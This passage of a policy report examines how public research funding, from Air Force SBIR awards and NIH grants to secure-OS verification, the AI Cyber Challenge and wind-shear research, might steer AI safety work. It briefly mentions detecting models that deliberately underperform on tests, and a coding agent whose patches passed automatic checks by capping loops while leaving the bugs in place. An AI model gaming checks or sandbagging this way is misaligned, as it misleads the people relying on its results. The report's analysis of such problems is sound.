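Researchers can change their proposals much more easily than their laboratory work. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, scientists from several countries described tailoring their topics and methods to what they thought would win money. Some grants also pay for work not in the proposal. One medical researcher described large proposals written to generate income, with a small fraction of the money going to the basic research the scientist actually wanted to do. Scientists interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* said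 they kept watching for signs of which topics funders favoured.

Such comments can't show how common the practice is, but some broader evidence suggests that proposals change more than results. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares large European Union and NIH health programmes. In both, funding policy clearly affected the descriptions of funded projects and had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers.

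A call may also influence scientists who receive no money from it. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), a draft whose results could still change, examines 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with similar scientists who had not applied, then tracked how closely each group's papers resembled the text of the call. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants.

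Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and collaborators, so some pursue the work even without the grant. In that case, comparing winners and losers would miss much of a programme's effect, because the losers changed direction too. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, regardless of the programme. Matching scientists on their past work can't fully rule this out, because their earlier papers don't show what they planned to do next.

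A funder could test these explanations by checking when rejected applicants first worked on the topic. If they started before the call opened, the call probably did not cause the change.

### Open and tightly specified calls

A funder that wants a new technique has to decide how precisely to describe it. The US Air Force tried two approaches in its part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies give research awards to small firms. Its conventional competitions specified the technology it wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

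*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared firms just above and just below the cutoff for an Air Force award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals by those scores. Suppose it had enough money for six awards in one competition. The firms ranked sixth and seventh were probably very similar, but only the sixth won. If firms just above the cutoff do better later, across many competitions, the award is the likely reason. Evaluators could not easily push a favourite over the cutoff, because they did not decide where it fell.

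The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023.

| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
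| At least one patent | about 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| At least one highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | Not given here | No effect | Higher chance |

The most important result here is that winning an award did not make the military more likely to buy from the firm, even though the Air Force had written the specification itself. A failure to attract venture capital would be less surprising for a firm developing a replacement for silver paint. Specified awards mostly led to more awards. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in, although the firms become tied to a programme rather than a technology.

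Howell and colleagues conclude that openness itself makes a difference. Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, but the results did not depend on the younger or smaller firms. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to specified competitions. Within the conventional programme, awards on more loosely worded topics did increase patenting.

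The open programme worked partly by letting firms adapt products they were already developing for commercial customers. A start-up could then show investors that the military was interested. Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017, received its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756m in military contracts by the end of 2023.

Open awards led to more innovation, but firms could win them without changing direction, which is a drawback for a government that wants a neglected safety technique developed. An entirely open call for AI safety research would probably attract many proposals for work that already has customers. A better call might name a problem, such as detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, and let applicants choose the method. The result for loosely worded topics gives this approach some support.

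The study measures contracts, investment and patents, so it can't show whether the resulting technology was safer or better for society. The estimates are most reliable for firms near the cutoff for an award, although results were similar across the whole sample. Two of the economists had ties to the programme. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee during the research.

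### Whether companies cut their own spending

The Cato Institute's *Mission Lost* (2026) argues that NIH funding crowded out private money that would have achieved more. This argument is unsurprising from a libertarian think tank, but it deserves testing.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) uses an oddity in how NIH awards grants to identify areas of research that received more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. NIH's institutes mostly hold budgets for particular diseases, while its review panels cover scientific subjects. A panel on bacteria might rate two proposals equally, one for the cancer institute and one for the heart institute. If the cancer institute has more money to spare that year, only its proposal may win.

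Azoulay and colleagues found that an additional $10m in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents from drug and biotechnology companies. They counted company patents that built on work in the area even if NIH had not paid for that particular work. If public research had only replaced what companies were doing, the total should not have risen. More than half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to address, which is good for medicine as a whole but a problem for anyone who wants to steer research precisely with public money.

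The result is strong evidence against complete crowding out, but patent counts do not measure company spending. A company could use public research to patent more while spending less on its own research. The study also does not settle whether charities would have given more to medical research if NIH had given less.

Tracing existing products back to public grants is easier but provides weaker evidence. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study he wrote with Azoulay, Li and Sampat. They used old review scores to identify the grants between 1980 and 2007 that NIH would not have made with a 40% smaller budget, then looked for approved drugs linked to those grants. Such a link suggests that companies benefited from public research, but another laboratory might have made the same discovery a year later.

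Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied spending directly in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in wealthy countries and firms in France. Governments may give more to industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the economists used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 5% to 6%, an effect called crowding in.

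That percentage does not carry over directly to AI. Adding 10% to the basic budget of Britain's AI Security Institute would cost about $8m a year. The rough estimate given earlier for Anthropic's safety computing was $170m a quarter, or $680m a year, and 5% of that is $34m. It seems very unlikely that a single American company would spend $34m more because a British institute received an extra $8m. The relationship may hold where government is a major customer, but not where public spending is tiny compared with private spending.

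In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000), Scott Wallsten studied small publicly traded companies in the same small-business programme as Howell's Air Force firms. He concluded that the awards crowded out the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell's earlier study of Energy Department awards, by contrast, found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital. Both findings may be right, because a publicly traded company can usually raise money elsewhere, while a start-up may need an award to build its first prototype.

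Money can also fail to increase research when there are too few scientists, as Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and training more scientists takes years, so if the government suddenly pays for more research, part of the money raises the wages of existing researchers. Goolsbee found this effect in American wage data, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. He estimated that conventional estimates of the effect of government research spending could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

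### What $10m might buy

These findings can be combined in a rough calculation. Let B be the budget, a the share of the funded work that scientists would have done anyway, and m the cost of getting the research from the scientists the programme recruits, where 1 is the normal cost. Then

additional research in the new direction = B × (1 − a) ÷ m

Suppose a government has $10m for a neglected safety technique and can recruit from three groups. The values of a are invented. For neighbouring researchers, m is near the top of the range that Myers found when he compared awards given to the same scientist, and for distant researchers it is the fourfold price he found.

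| Researchers recruited | Share they would have done anyway (a) | Relative cost (m) | Additional research, at normal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists already working on the technique | 70% | 1 | $3.0m |
| Researchers in a neighbouring field | 40% | 1.2 | $5.0m |
| Researchers in a distant field | 5% | 4 | $2.4m |

Specialists are cheap to recruit, but most of their work would have happened without the programme. Researchers from distant areas are expensive to attract, though they would do almost none of the work otherwise. In this example, the government does best by funding researchers from neighbouring areas, provided they would have done less than 64% of the work anyway. For a programme on monitoring AI agents, a good candidate might be a specialist in adversarial robustness who has never studied monitoring.

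The calculation assumes that the extra cost produces no research because it pays for things like new equipment and time spent learning. But a scientist who receives a fourfold grant could spend much of it on research. If she spent all of it that way, the distant group would produce up to $9.5m of additional research, the most of the three groups. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the extra cost pays for the move itself or for more work afterwards, and the fourfold estimate doesn't separate the two.

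Higher wages would reduce all these figures. If the calculation is 30% to 50% too high, the $5.0m for neighbouring researchers becomes $3.3m to $3.8m. A single $10m programme would hardly raise wages across the AI industry, but it could raise them in a speciality with only a few dozen experienced people.

The gains may also be temporary. If researchers return to their old topics after four or five years, as they did in Myers's study, the government has to keep paying to keep them on the new ones. This hardly matters for a test that takes three years to build, but it matters much more for adversarial training, which needs constant revision.

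### How well these results apply to AI

Changing topic is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs over $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may need new equipment. A researcher who moves from image recognition to interpretability can use many of the same chips and much of the same software, though she would still have to read a new literature and lose some of the advantage of her reputation. The fourfold price therefore likely overstates the cost of moving between related areas of AI, although nobody seems to have measured that cost.

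On the other hand, AI researchers have better alternatives to a grant. A biomedical scientist who ignores a targeted NIH call can usually apply for another grant and stay at her university. An AI researcher may also be able to join a frontier developer, which will offer more pay and computing power. A targeted grant may therefore work best on people who already want to stay in universities or the public sector, and they may be a small share of those with experience of frontier models.

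Crowding out in AI may appear in hiring before it appears in budgets. If Britain's AI Security Institute hires an interpretability researcher from Anthropic, public spending on interpretability rises while the number of people working on it stays the same. Anthropic may train a replacement, but this could take a year or more. An evaluator would therefore learn more from counting experienced researchers and checking where they worked before than from tracking spending. When a doctoral student develops a technique with public money and then joins a developer, the loss is smaller than it looks because the student brings the technique to a company that can use it.

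Funding students could avoid some of these problems, because they have less past work to abandon. A scheme like Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship might therefore change the direction of research more cheaply than a call for professors. This wasn't tested in the NIH evidence. Myers mostly studied scientists with established specialities, and in his comparison of grants, only 20% of targeted applications came from new investigators, against 26% of ordinary ones. Students also take several years to become productive.

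The defence results probably apply better to AI start-ups than to frontier developers. A young firm that sells safety tests to government agencies is in much the same position as the firms in the Air Force study. It has little money, and investors can see from an award that a large customer is interested. Anthropic does not need this help. A small award could still interest it in a particular project, but would not change what it can afford.

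Defence research also has a likely buyer, which most AI safety research lacks. Howell and colleagues cite Belenzon and Cioaca, who found that government research contracts draw in private research spending because firms hope to win later contracts without competing for them. A grant for a better test of deception offers no such prospect unless a purchasing condition backs it. Where there is no likely buyer, the crowding in found in defence is a poor guide to how AI safety grants will affect private spending.

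Free government testing could lead developers to do less testing themselves. A company might save money by leaving some tests for dangerous abilities to Britain's AI Security Institute. There is no clear evidence that this has happened, and companies have other reasons to run their own tests. A government could reduce the risk by asking for a developer's results before it starts testing, so that public money pays for checking those results and for tests the company has not tried.

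AI funders could gather better evidence from their own programmes. They already score proposals, so they could keep the rankings and track applicants on both sides of the funding cutoff. The Alignment Project's 60 or so projects are too few for a reliable comparison, given that Howell and colleagues used more than 2,000 firms. Several funders would have to combine their records, including what rejected applicants worked on afterwards.

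## Fifty years of government-funded computer security research

AI safety grants are too recent to show whether the techniques they funded are still in use ten years later, but computer security research is old enough to check. In the early 1970s, the US Defense Department began paying for operating systems that would keep secrets even from a hostile program, and for mathematical proof that they worked. This research is probably the closest parallel to AI assurance research, because officials wanted strong evidence about software too complex to test fully, and the companies selling the software saw little profit in providing that evidence.

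### Paying for proof in the 1970s

Computer security became a problem when time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine, but expert teams that tried to break into existing systems always succeeded. In 1972, a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the Air Force $100m a year. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), the panel proposed an $8m research programme and reported that almost nobody was working on a solution. The panel had a reason to say this because it wanted funding, but if it was right, nearly all the research that followed would not have happened without government money.

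The panel favoured a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every request for data. If the kernel works, a mistake elsewhere in the system cannot leak a secret. Mitre, a non-profit contractor, built a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions, small enough that someone might prove it correct.

A proof also needs a definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at Mitre, wrote one with two main rules. Nobody may read a file above their own clearance, and a program that is reading a secret file may not write to a less secret one. The second rule defeats a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while quietly copying secrets to a file that anyone can open.

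Proving that real software obeyed these rules was much harder than stating them. SRI, a research institute in California, started work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" (PSOS) in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. Seven years later, its researchers suggested that the P in PSOS might stand for "potentially". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel before stopping. The builders of Autodin II, a secure military network, ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification", and the Defense Department dropped the project in 1982.

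One project that did finish covered a little over 4,000 lines of code. There were fewer than 200 trained specialists, and each could verify two to six lines a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 8 to 23 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines.

Funding was also unreliable. Steven Lipner worked on the Air Force research at Mitre and later ran a secure-computing project at the computer maker Digital Equipment. His paper *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes a plan to rebuild Multics, an advanced time-sharing system, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the money ran out in 1976. DARPA sustained the field by supporting at least four other secure systems, but it mostly paid government contractors, who had no commercial product to put the results in.

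The research produced lasting tools. SRI's grants supported Robert Boyer, who built a theorem prover with J. Strother Moore. Engineers still use a descendant of it. But by 1980 the Defense Department had no verified operating system it could buy.

### The Orange Book

Stephen Walker, who oversaw computer security in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, tried a different approach, in which computer companies would build secure products for the general market and the government would evaluate them. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened an evaluation centre in 1981 and published its criteria in 1983. The criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of their cover, became an official Defense Department standard in 1985.

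Products that offered little or no protection went into class D. Each of the six classes above it included the requirements of those below.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no old data left in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces secrecy labels on files | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
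| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof of that fit, using an approved tool | 4 |

The counts are totals of Lipner's yearly figures. They include new versions of products that had already passed, so fewer than four separate products may have reached A1.

Even an A1 proof covered only the design, so a programmer could still make mistakes when turning it into code. An early draft had a higher class, A2, for systems with verified code, but the final version reduced it to a section on future possibilities because proving code was too slow. Boyer and Moore called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anyone finished, the company would be selling a version three or four releases later. Neumann had the better practical argument,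 since code could be proved at a rate of two to six lines a day.

The same delay put off buyers. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market for a B3 system, so Honeywell aimed for B3. Digital Equipment started planning a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and was still testing it with customers in late 1989. By then many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations, and the product could not connect to Ethernet. Export controls would probably have blocked sales even to some NATO allies, and Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the product.

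Secure systems could also be frustrating to use. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, had earlier worked on ADEPT-50, a secure system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. He recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that each new file took on the highest secrecy level of any file the user had opened in that session, and that only people with access to all those files could open it. Users regularly created files that nobody else could read, and some that they could not reopen themselves.

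The government was an unreliable customer. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a developer who saw agencies ask for strong security in requests for proposals and then waive or weaken the requirement. Secure systems were expensive because they had few buyers, and long evaluations left them with old technology, so the next agency had even more reason to choose something cheaper and less secure.

Agencies were much firmer about C2. A 1987 policy required it for systems that handled national security information, and the number of completed evaluations rose from an average of three or four a year to 17 in 1994. By then an agency would have struggled to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed. This outcome depended on a committed buyer, and the features it insisted on were fairly modest. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them anyway.

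Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. Companies hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't help the programmers. Researchers spent years on secrecy labels that commercial customers never wanted. Banks, for example, worried more about someone altering their data than about someone reading it. This is good evidence for the fear that a sponsor will steer a field towards its own needs. The NSA also required developers of approved proof tools to port them to Multics, just as the rest of the world was leaving such systems. Export controls then limited who could use the tools. Walker complained that the agency was killing technologies it ought to promote.

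An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. Heiser (2021) notes in *Verification and seL4* that the NSA later stopped certifying products at the scheme's higher levels, which removed much of the remaining official demand for proof.

### seL4

Researchers at NICTA, a centre funded largely by the Australian government, and the University of New South Wales eventually proved a whole kernel correct, down to its code. The kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. It is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the most basic functions of an operating system, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs.

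In 2009, the team completed a computer-checked proof that the C code behaves only as its specification allows. This rules out whole families of common bugs, including the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and lets an attacker take control. At first the team had to assume that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof to those instructions and also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and controls the flow of information. The proofs still assume that the hardware works, and they do not cover timing leaks, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes.

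Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total effort at 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in fewer than ten. The difference went into research, tools and proof libraries that others could then use, and that a company would struggle to charge for. The group's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates the cost without these one-off investments at less than $400 per line, or about $3.5m for the kernel. That is two to three times the cost of a similar kernel with no proof. Conventional certification at a high level costs about $1,000 per line and gives weaker assurance. All these figures come from people who had done the work but also wanted to promote verification.

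Faster verification does not seem to explain seL4's success. The team verified 8,700 lines in 25 person-years, or about one and a half lines per person per day, which is no faster than in the early 1980s. The comparison is rough, because the seL4 team also designed and wrote the kernel, and proved far more about it. Even so, the project's success seems to have depended mainly on a funder that kept the team together for years without a buyer, and on the team's decision to design the kernel and the proof together.

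### Drones and helicopters

DARPA then paid to put such methods into vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ended in 2017 after three 18-month phases. It paired open research vehicles with restricted ones that companies or the military already had. For example, researchers tried their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

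DARPA also hired professional attackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, all the source code and all the design documents. In the first round, the attackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

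The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, partly in new programming languages that prevent memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. After 16 months, the attackers got the new source code and another six weeks to break in, but failed. The new quadcopter had about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation, so the security work had reduced functionality, at least at that stage.

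Failed attacks are weak evidence of security by themselves. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the Anderson panel, had warned that a system might survive only because its attackers lacked skill or imagination. The proofs ruled out the flaws they covered, however skilled or imaginative the attackers were, but they did not cover jamming of the radio link. The attackers were also not allowed to touch the aircraft or exploit its hardware.

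The helicopter was a more convincing demonstration. In 2013, the attackers could have crashed the original Little Bird or sent it wherever they liked. In February 2017, it flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* attributes this to seL4, which isolated the infected parts from the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's software had not been formally verified, and Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion. A good engineering team could now use a technique that had once required one of 200 specialists, provided that specialists had already verified the kernel.

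HACMS benefited from long-funded research and from faster software for automated proofs. Fisher and colleagues cite a test of programs that solve large logical puzzles, a routine step in many such proofs. On the same computer, the best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. DARPA also provided a user for the research by bringing Boeing into the programme from the start.

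The wider influence of HACMS is harder to judge. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page reports that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier, but DARPA was judging its own work. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's success also led Congress to direct the Defense Department to study the tools, a much weaker commitment than refusing to buy software made without them.

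seL4 now runs in aircraft and connected devices, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, is a commercial product. Amazon's cloud business adopted formal methods because its engineers found that testing missed very rare errors, and in a system that size a one-in-a-million event happens every second. Amazon pays for the work because it bears the cost of those errors. DARPA is still trying to reduce the expertise defence contractors need to use formal methods. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists a newer programme, PROVERS, that aims to make the methods accessible to ordinary engineers. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was due to take over in February 2026 as head of ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme uses formal verification.

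### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's latest large experiment in software security was the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest that ran from 2023 to 2025 with support from the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. An earlier DARPA contest, in 2014–2016, had used simplified programs on an artificial computer design, but for this one the organisers planted flaws in real projects, such as the network tool Wireshark.

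DARPA (2024) announced $29.5m in prizes. The three winners of the final received $4m, $3m and $1.5m, so most of the money was for earlier stages. The organisers also gave each of the seven finalists $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, and no finalist used its whole allowance. These allowances removed much of the advantage that rich competitors usually have in prize contests.

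Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a scoring system that tried to reward whatever would save a programmer time. A patch earned three to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. Linking a flaw correctly to its patch could add up to seven points, and linking them wrongly could cost seven. Points for flaws and patches fell with time, to half at the deadline. Inaccurate teams also lost part of their score on each project. The published penalties fit the formula

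multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one at 50% lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. Competitors could therefore afford some speculative guesses, but not a flood of them.

The final ran for about 143 hours.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
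| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, as first announced | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The improvement since the semifinal is impressive but hard to interpret, because the rules and projects changed and the commercial models also improved.

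Counts of real flaws also differ. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Helen Woeste, who works for the non-profit group that handled the reports to software maintainers, says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate flaws but decided that some were not security problems. One project's documentation, for example, already warned users to expect the kind of error the systems had found.

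DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this was based on total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models. But finding a flaw, patching it and linking the two counted as three tasks, and several teams often did the same work. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams patched, excluding salaries and prize money. That may still be good value for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars to report one.

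The prize rewarded reliable engineering more than new ideas. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems of two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals. In later tests, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails. They concluded that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers belonged to competing teams or organised the contest, and Team Atlanta partly funded the study, but the conclusion is unflattering to the competitors.

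DARPA required teams to release their systems openly to receive the prize money, which may prove to be its most useful decision. A company with the same system could easily have kept it secret. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two of the resulting projects. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 other programs, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4m to help teams integrate their systems into critical software, but the teams have done much of the reported work so far. Zhang and colleagues warn that volunteer maintainers cannot afford the large cloud set-ups the systems need.

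It is less clear how much the prize sped up the underlying technique. By early 2026, general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview were very good at finding and repairing flaws, and AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build them. The low cost of the final depended on that private investment. DARPA probably contributed by making the tools public sooner and working out how to combine language models with older methods.

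### What AI does to the cost of proof

A patch that passes every test can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, on the planted flaws and got 53 patches that passed all the automatic checks. Experts who read the patches rejected 20 of them. To fix some endless loops, an agent had capped the number of repetitions and left the cause in place. Even the more accurate systems in the final produced wrong patches 16% to 21% of the time.

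Formal proof could catch many of these mistakes, and AI is making it much cheaper. A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each step mechanically, so it doesn't matter if the proof came from an unreliable model. Suppose that repeating the work on seL4 would take ten person-years, or about 18,000 hours. At the rates that Chen and colleagues used to compare researchers with AI agents, this would cost $2.7m for people and $72,000 for agents, before computing costs. This is only an illustration, because agents might need far more or far fewer hours than people, but at these rates they would cost less even if they needed ten times as many.

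The speed of verification may matter more than its price. Verified systems failed in the 1980s partly because the proofs took so long that the products were out of date. If AI agents can redo a proof every time a programmer changes the code, Neumann's objection would largely no longer apply, and government agencies would have less excuse for waiving the requirement as they did in the 1980s.

Even if AI agents wrote security proofs, people would still have to decide what to prove. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer called System Z, which answered every request by reducing all its files and users to the lowest secrecy level. He argued that it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's central theorem, although anyone could read everything on it. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model, but an AI agent given the same theorem as its specification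 could now quickly prove System Z "secure". As proofs become easier to produce, governments would do more good by paying people to write and challenge specifications.

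## Safety research in aviation, power plants and nuclear reactors

US agencies paid for research on secure computers, then often waived their own security requirements when they bought computers. Airlines and power companies could not ignore safety research so easily, because regulators made them install equipment that public laboratories were still improving. In nuclear power, the US Navy chose the reactor first, and safety researchers had to work with it.

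### Wind shear

Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The most dangerous kind for an aircraft near the ground is a microburst, a column of cold air that falls from a cloud, hits the ground and spreads in every direction. A pilot flying into one first meets a headwind, which lifts the aircraft and may tempt the pilot to reduce power. Seconds later the wind comes from behind, and the aircraft loses speed and sinks. Airline accidents involving wind shear killed over 400 people from the 1970s onwards, according to *Wind-Shear System Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Hallowell and Cho, 2010).

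Scientists first had to establish that microbursts were real. The meteorologist Ted Fujita proposed their existence in the 1970s, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, his colleagues expected downdrafts to weaken before they reached the ground. In the summer of 1982, a publicly funded project detected about 99 microbursts near Denver's airport. UCAR's *Joint Airport Weather Studies Project (JAWS Historical)* explains that most came from high clouds that dropped little rain, so pilots could see almost no sign of them.

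In August 1985, a microburst brought down a Delta airliner at Dallas, killing 137 people. In *Airborne Trailblazer*, a history of NASA's research aircraft, Wallace (1994) judges that the wind-shear research of the late 1980s would probably not have happened without the pressure that followed the crash. According to Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer*, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reached their main agreement to develop an onboard detector on 24 July 1986.

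Without waiting for the results, the FAA issued *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988), which gave airlines until January 1991 to fit their jets with equipment that warns of wind shear and guides the pilot out of it, or until January 1993 if they converted their fleets in stages. The two systems the FAA had already approved were reactive, meaning that they sounded an alarm only once the aircraft was in the wind shear. Some critics wanted the agency to wait for predictive systems, which detect wind shear ahead of the aircraft, and warned that the rule might slow their development. The agency replied that predictive systems were at least ten years away and that training alone had not stopped the accidents.

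The equipment would cost $372.2m over 16 years, or about $53,000 for each of some 7,000 aircraft. Including training, the total discounted cost was $246.5m. The FAA expected wind-shear accidents to cause discounted losses of $451.8m if nothing changed, so the rule would have to prevent 55% of them to cover its cost. The agency admitted it could not estimate how many the rule would prevent.

Meanwhile, NASA's researchers needed a measure of danger that a detector could calculate. They used the F-factor, which in simplified form is

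F = (growth in tailwind per second ÷ g) + (downdraft speed ÷ airspeed)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. Scientists have recorded wind changes of 40 metres per second across 4 km. An airliner flying at 75 metres per second would cross that distance in about 53 seconds, so the first term would be just under 0.08. A downdraft of 5 metres per second would add just under 0.07. The engines would then need spare thrust equal to about 14% of the aircraft's weight merely to hold its speed and height, which may be more than a heavy airliner has.

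A Doppler radar can estimate the change in wind from a distance by measuring how fast raindrops are moving towards or away from the aircraft. The researchers had to show that it could do this near the ground, where buildings and cars also reflect the signal. NASA fitted a Boeing 737 with radar and infrared sensors, and in 1992 its crew deliberately flew into microbursts so that the researchers could compare the sensors' predictions with what happened to the aircraft. According to Wallace, such demonstrations and early work with industry engineers won acceptance for new techniques at a time when published papers no longer persuaded airlines or manufacturers.

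The FAA also changed the rule to accommodate the research. *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements* (1990) allowed airlines to use predictive systems once the agency had approved them. American, Northwest and Continental later received exemptions until the end of 1995, which gave them time to adopt the new technology. The first predictive radar won approval in 1994, six years after the FAA had said it would take at least ten years.

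Wind-shear accidents became much rarer, but the decline began before any airline had this radar. The FAA counted 17 such accidents among US airlines in the 15 years to 1985. In June 1989, the airlines' trade association pointed out that there had been none for 42 months. At the old rate, the chance of going that long without one was only about 2%, so the rate had probably fallen. The association credited pilot training, which most airlines had introduced voluntarily. The FAA thought better forecasts, more alert air traffic controllers and luck might also have helped. Its main training package reached airlines only in July 1987, nearly halfway through those 42 months, which supports the agency's caution about crediting training alone.

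Figures from the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) suggest there were about two wind-shear accidents between 1994 and 2003 (1.6% of weather-related accidents), or roughly 0.2 a year, compared with 1.1 a year before. The two counts may classify accidents differently, since the later one lists thunderstorms and other wind separately. In July 1994, a USAir jet flew into a microburst at Charlotte, North Carolina, and 37 people died. The jet's reactive wind-shear system gave no warning because its software was less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving.

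Without the NASA programme, airlines would still have had training, ground-based detectors and reactive alarms. Some companies were already developing predictive systems, so a private firm would probably have produced one eventually. The programme most likely brought predictive systems forward by several years and gave the FAA a sound way to test them. The earlier weather research may have mattered more, because pilots could not train for a hazard that most meteorologists did not believe existed.

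### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust gas, usually by spraying it with a mixture of limestone and water. Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, but removing it produces no extra electricity, so power companies had little reason to buy scrubbers until the law required them to cut emissions. A London power station had scrubbers in 1926, yet American plants were operating only three scrubber units in 1971, after 16 years of federal research funding.

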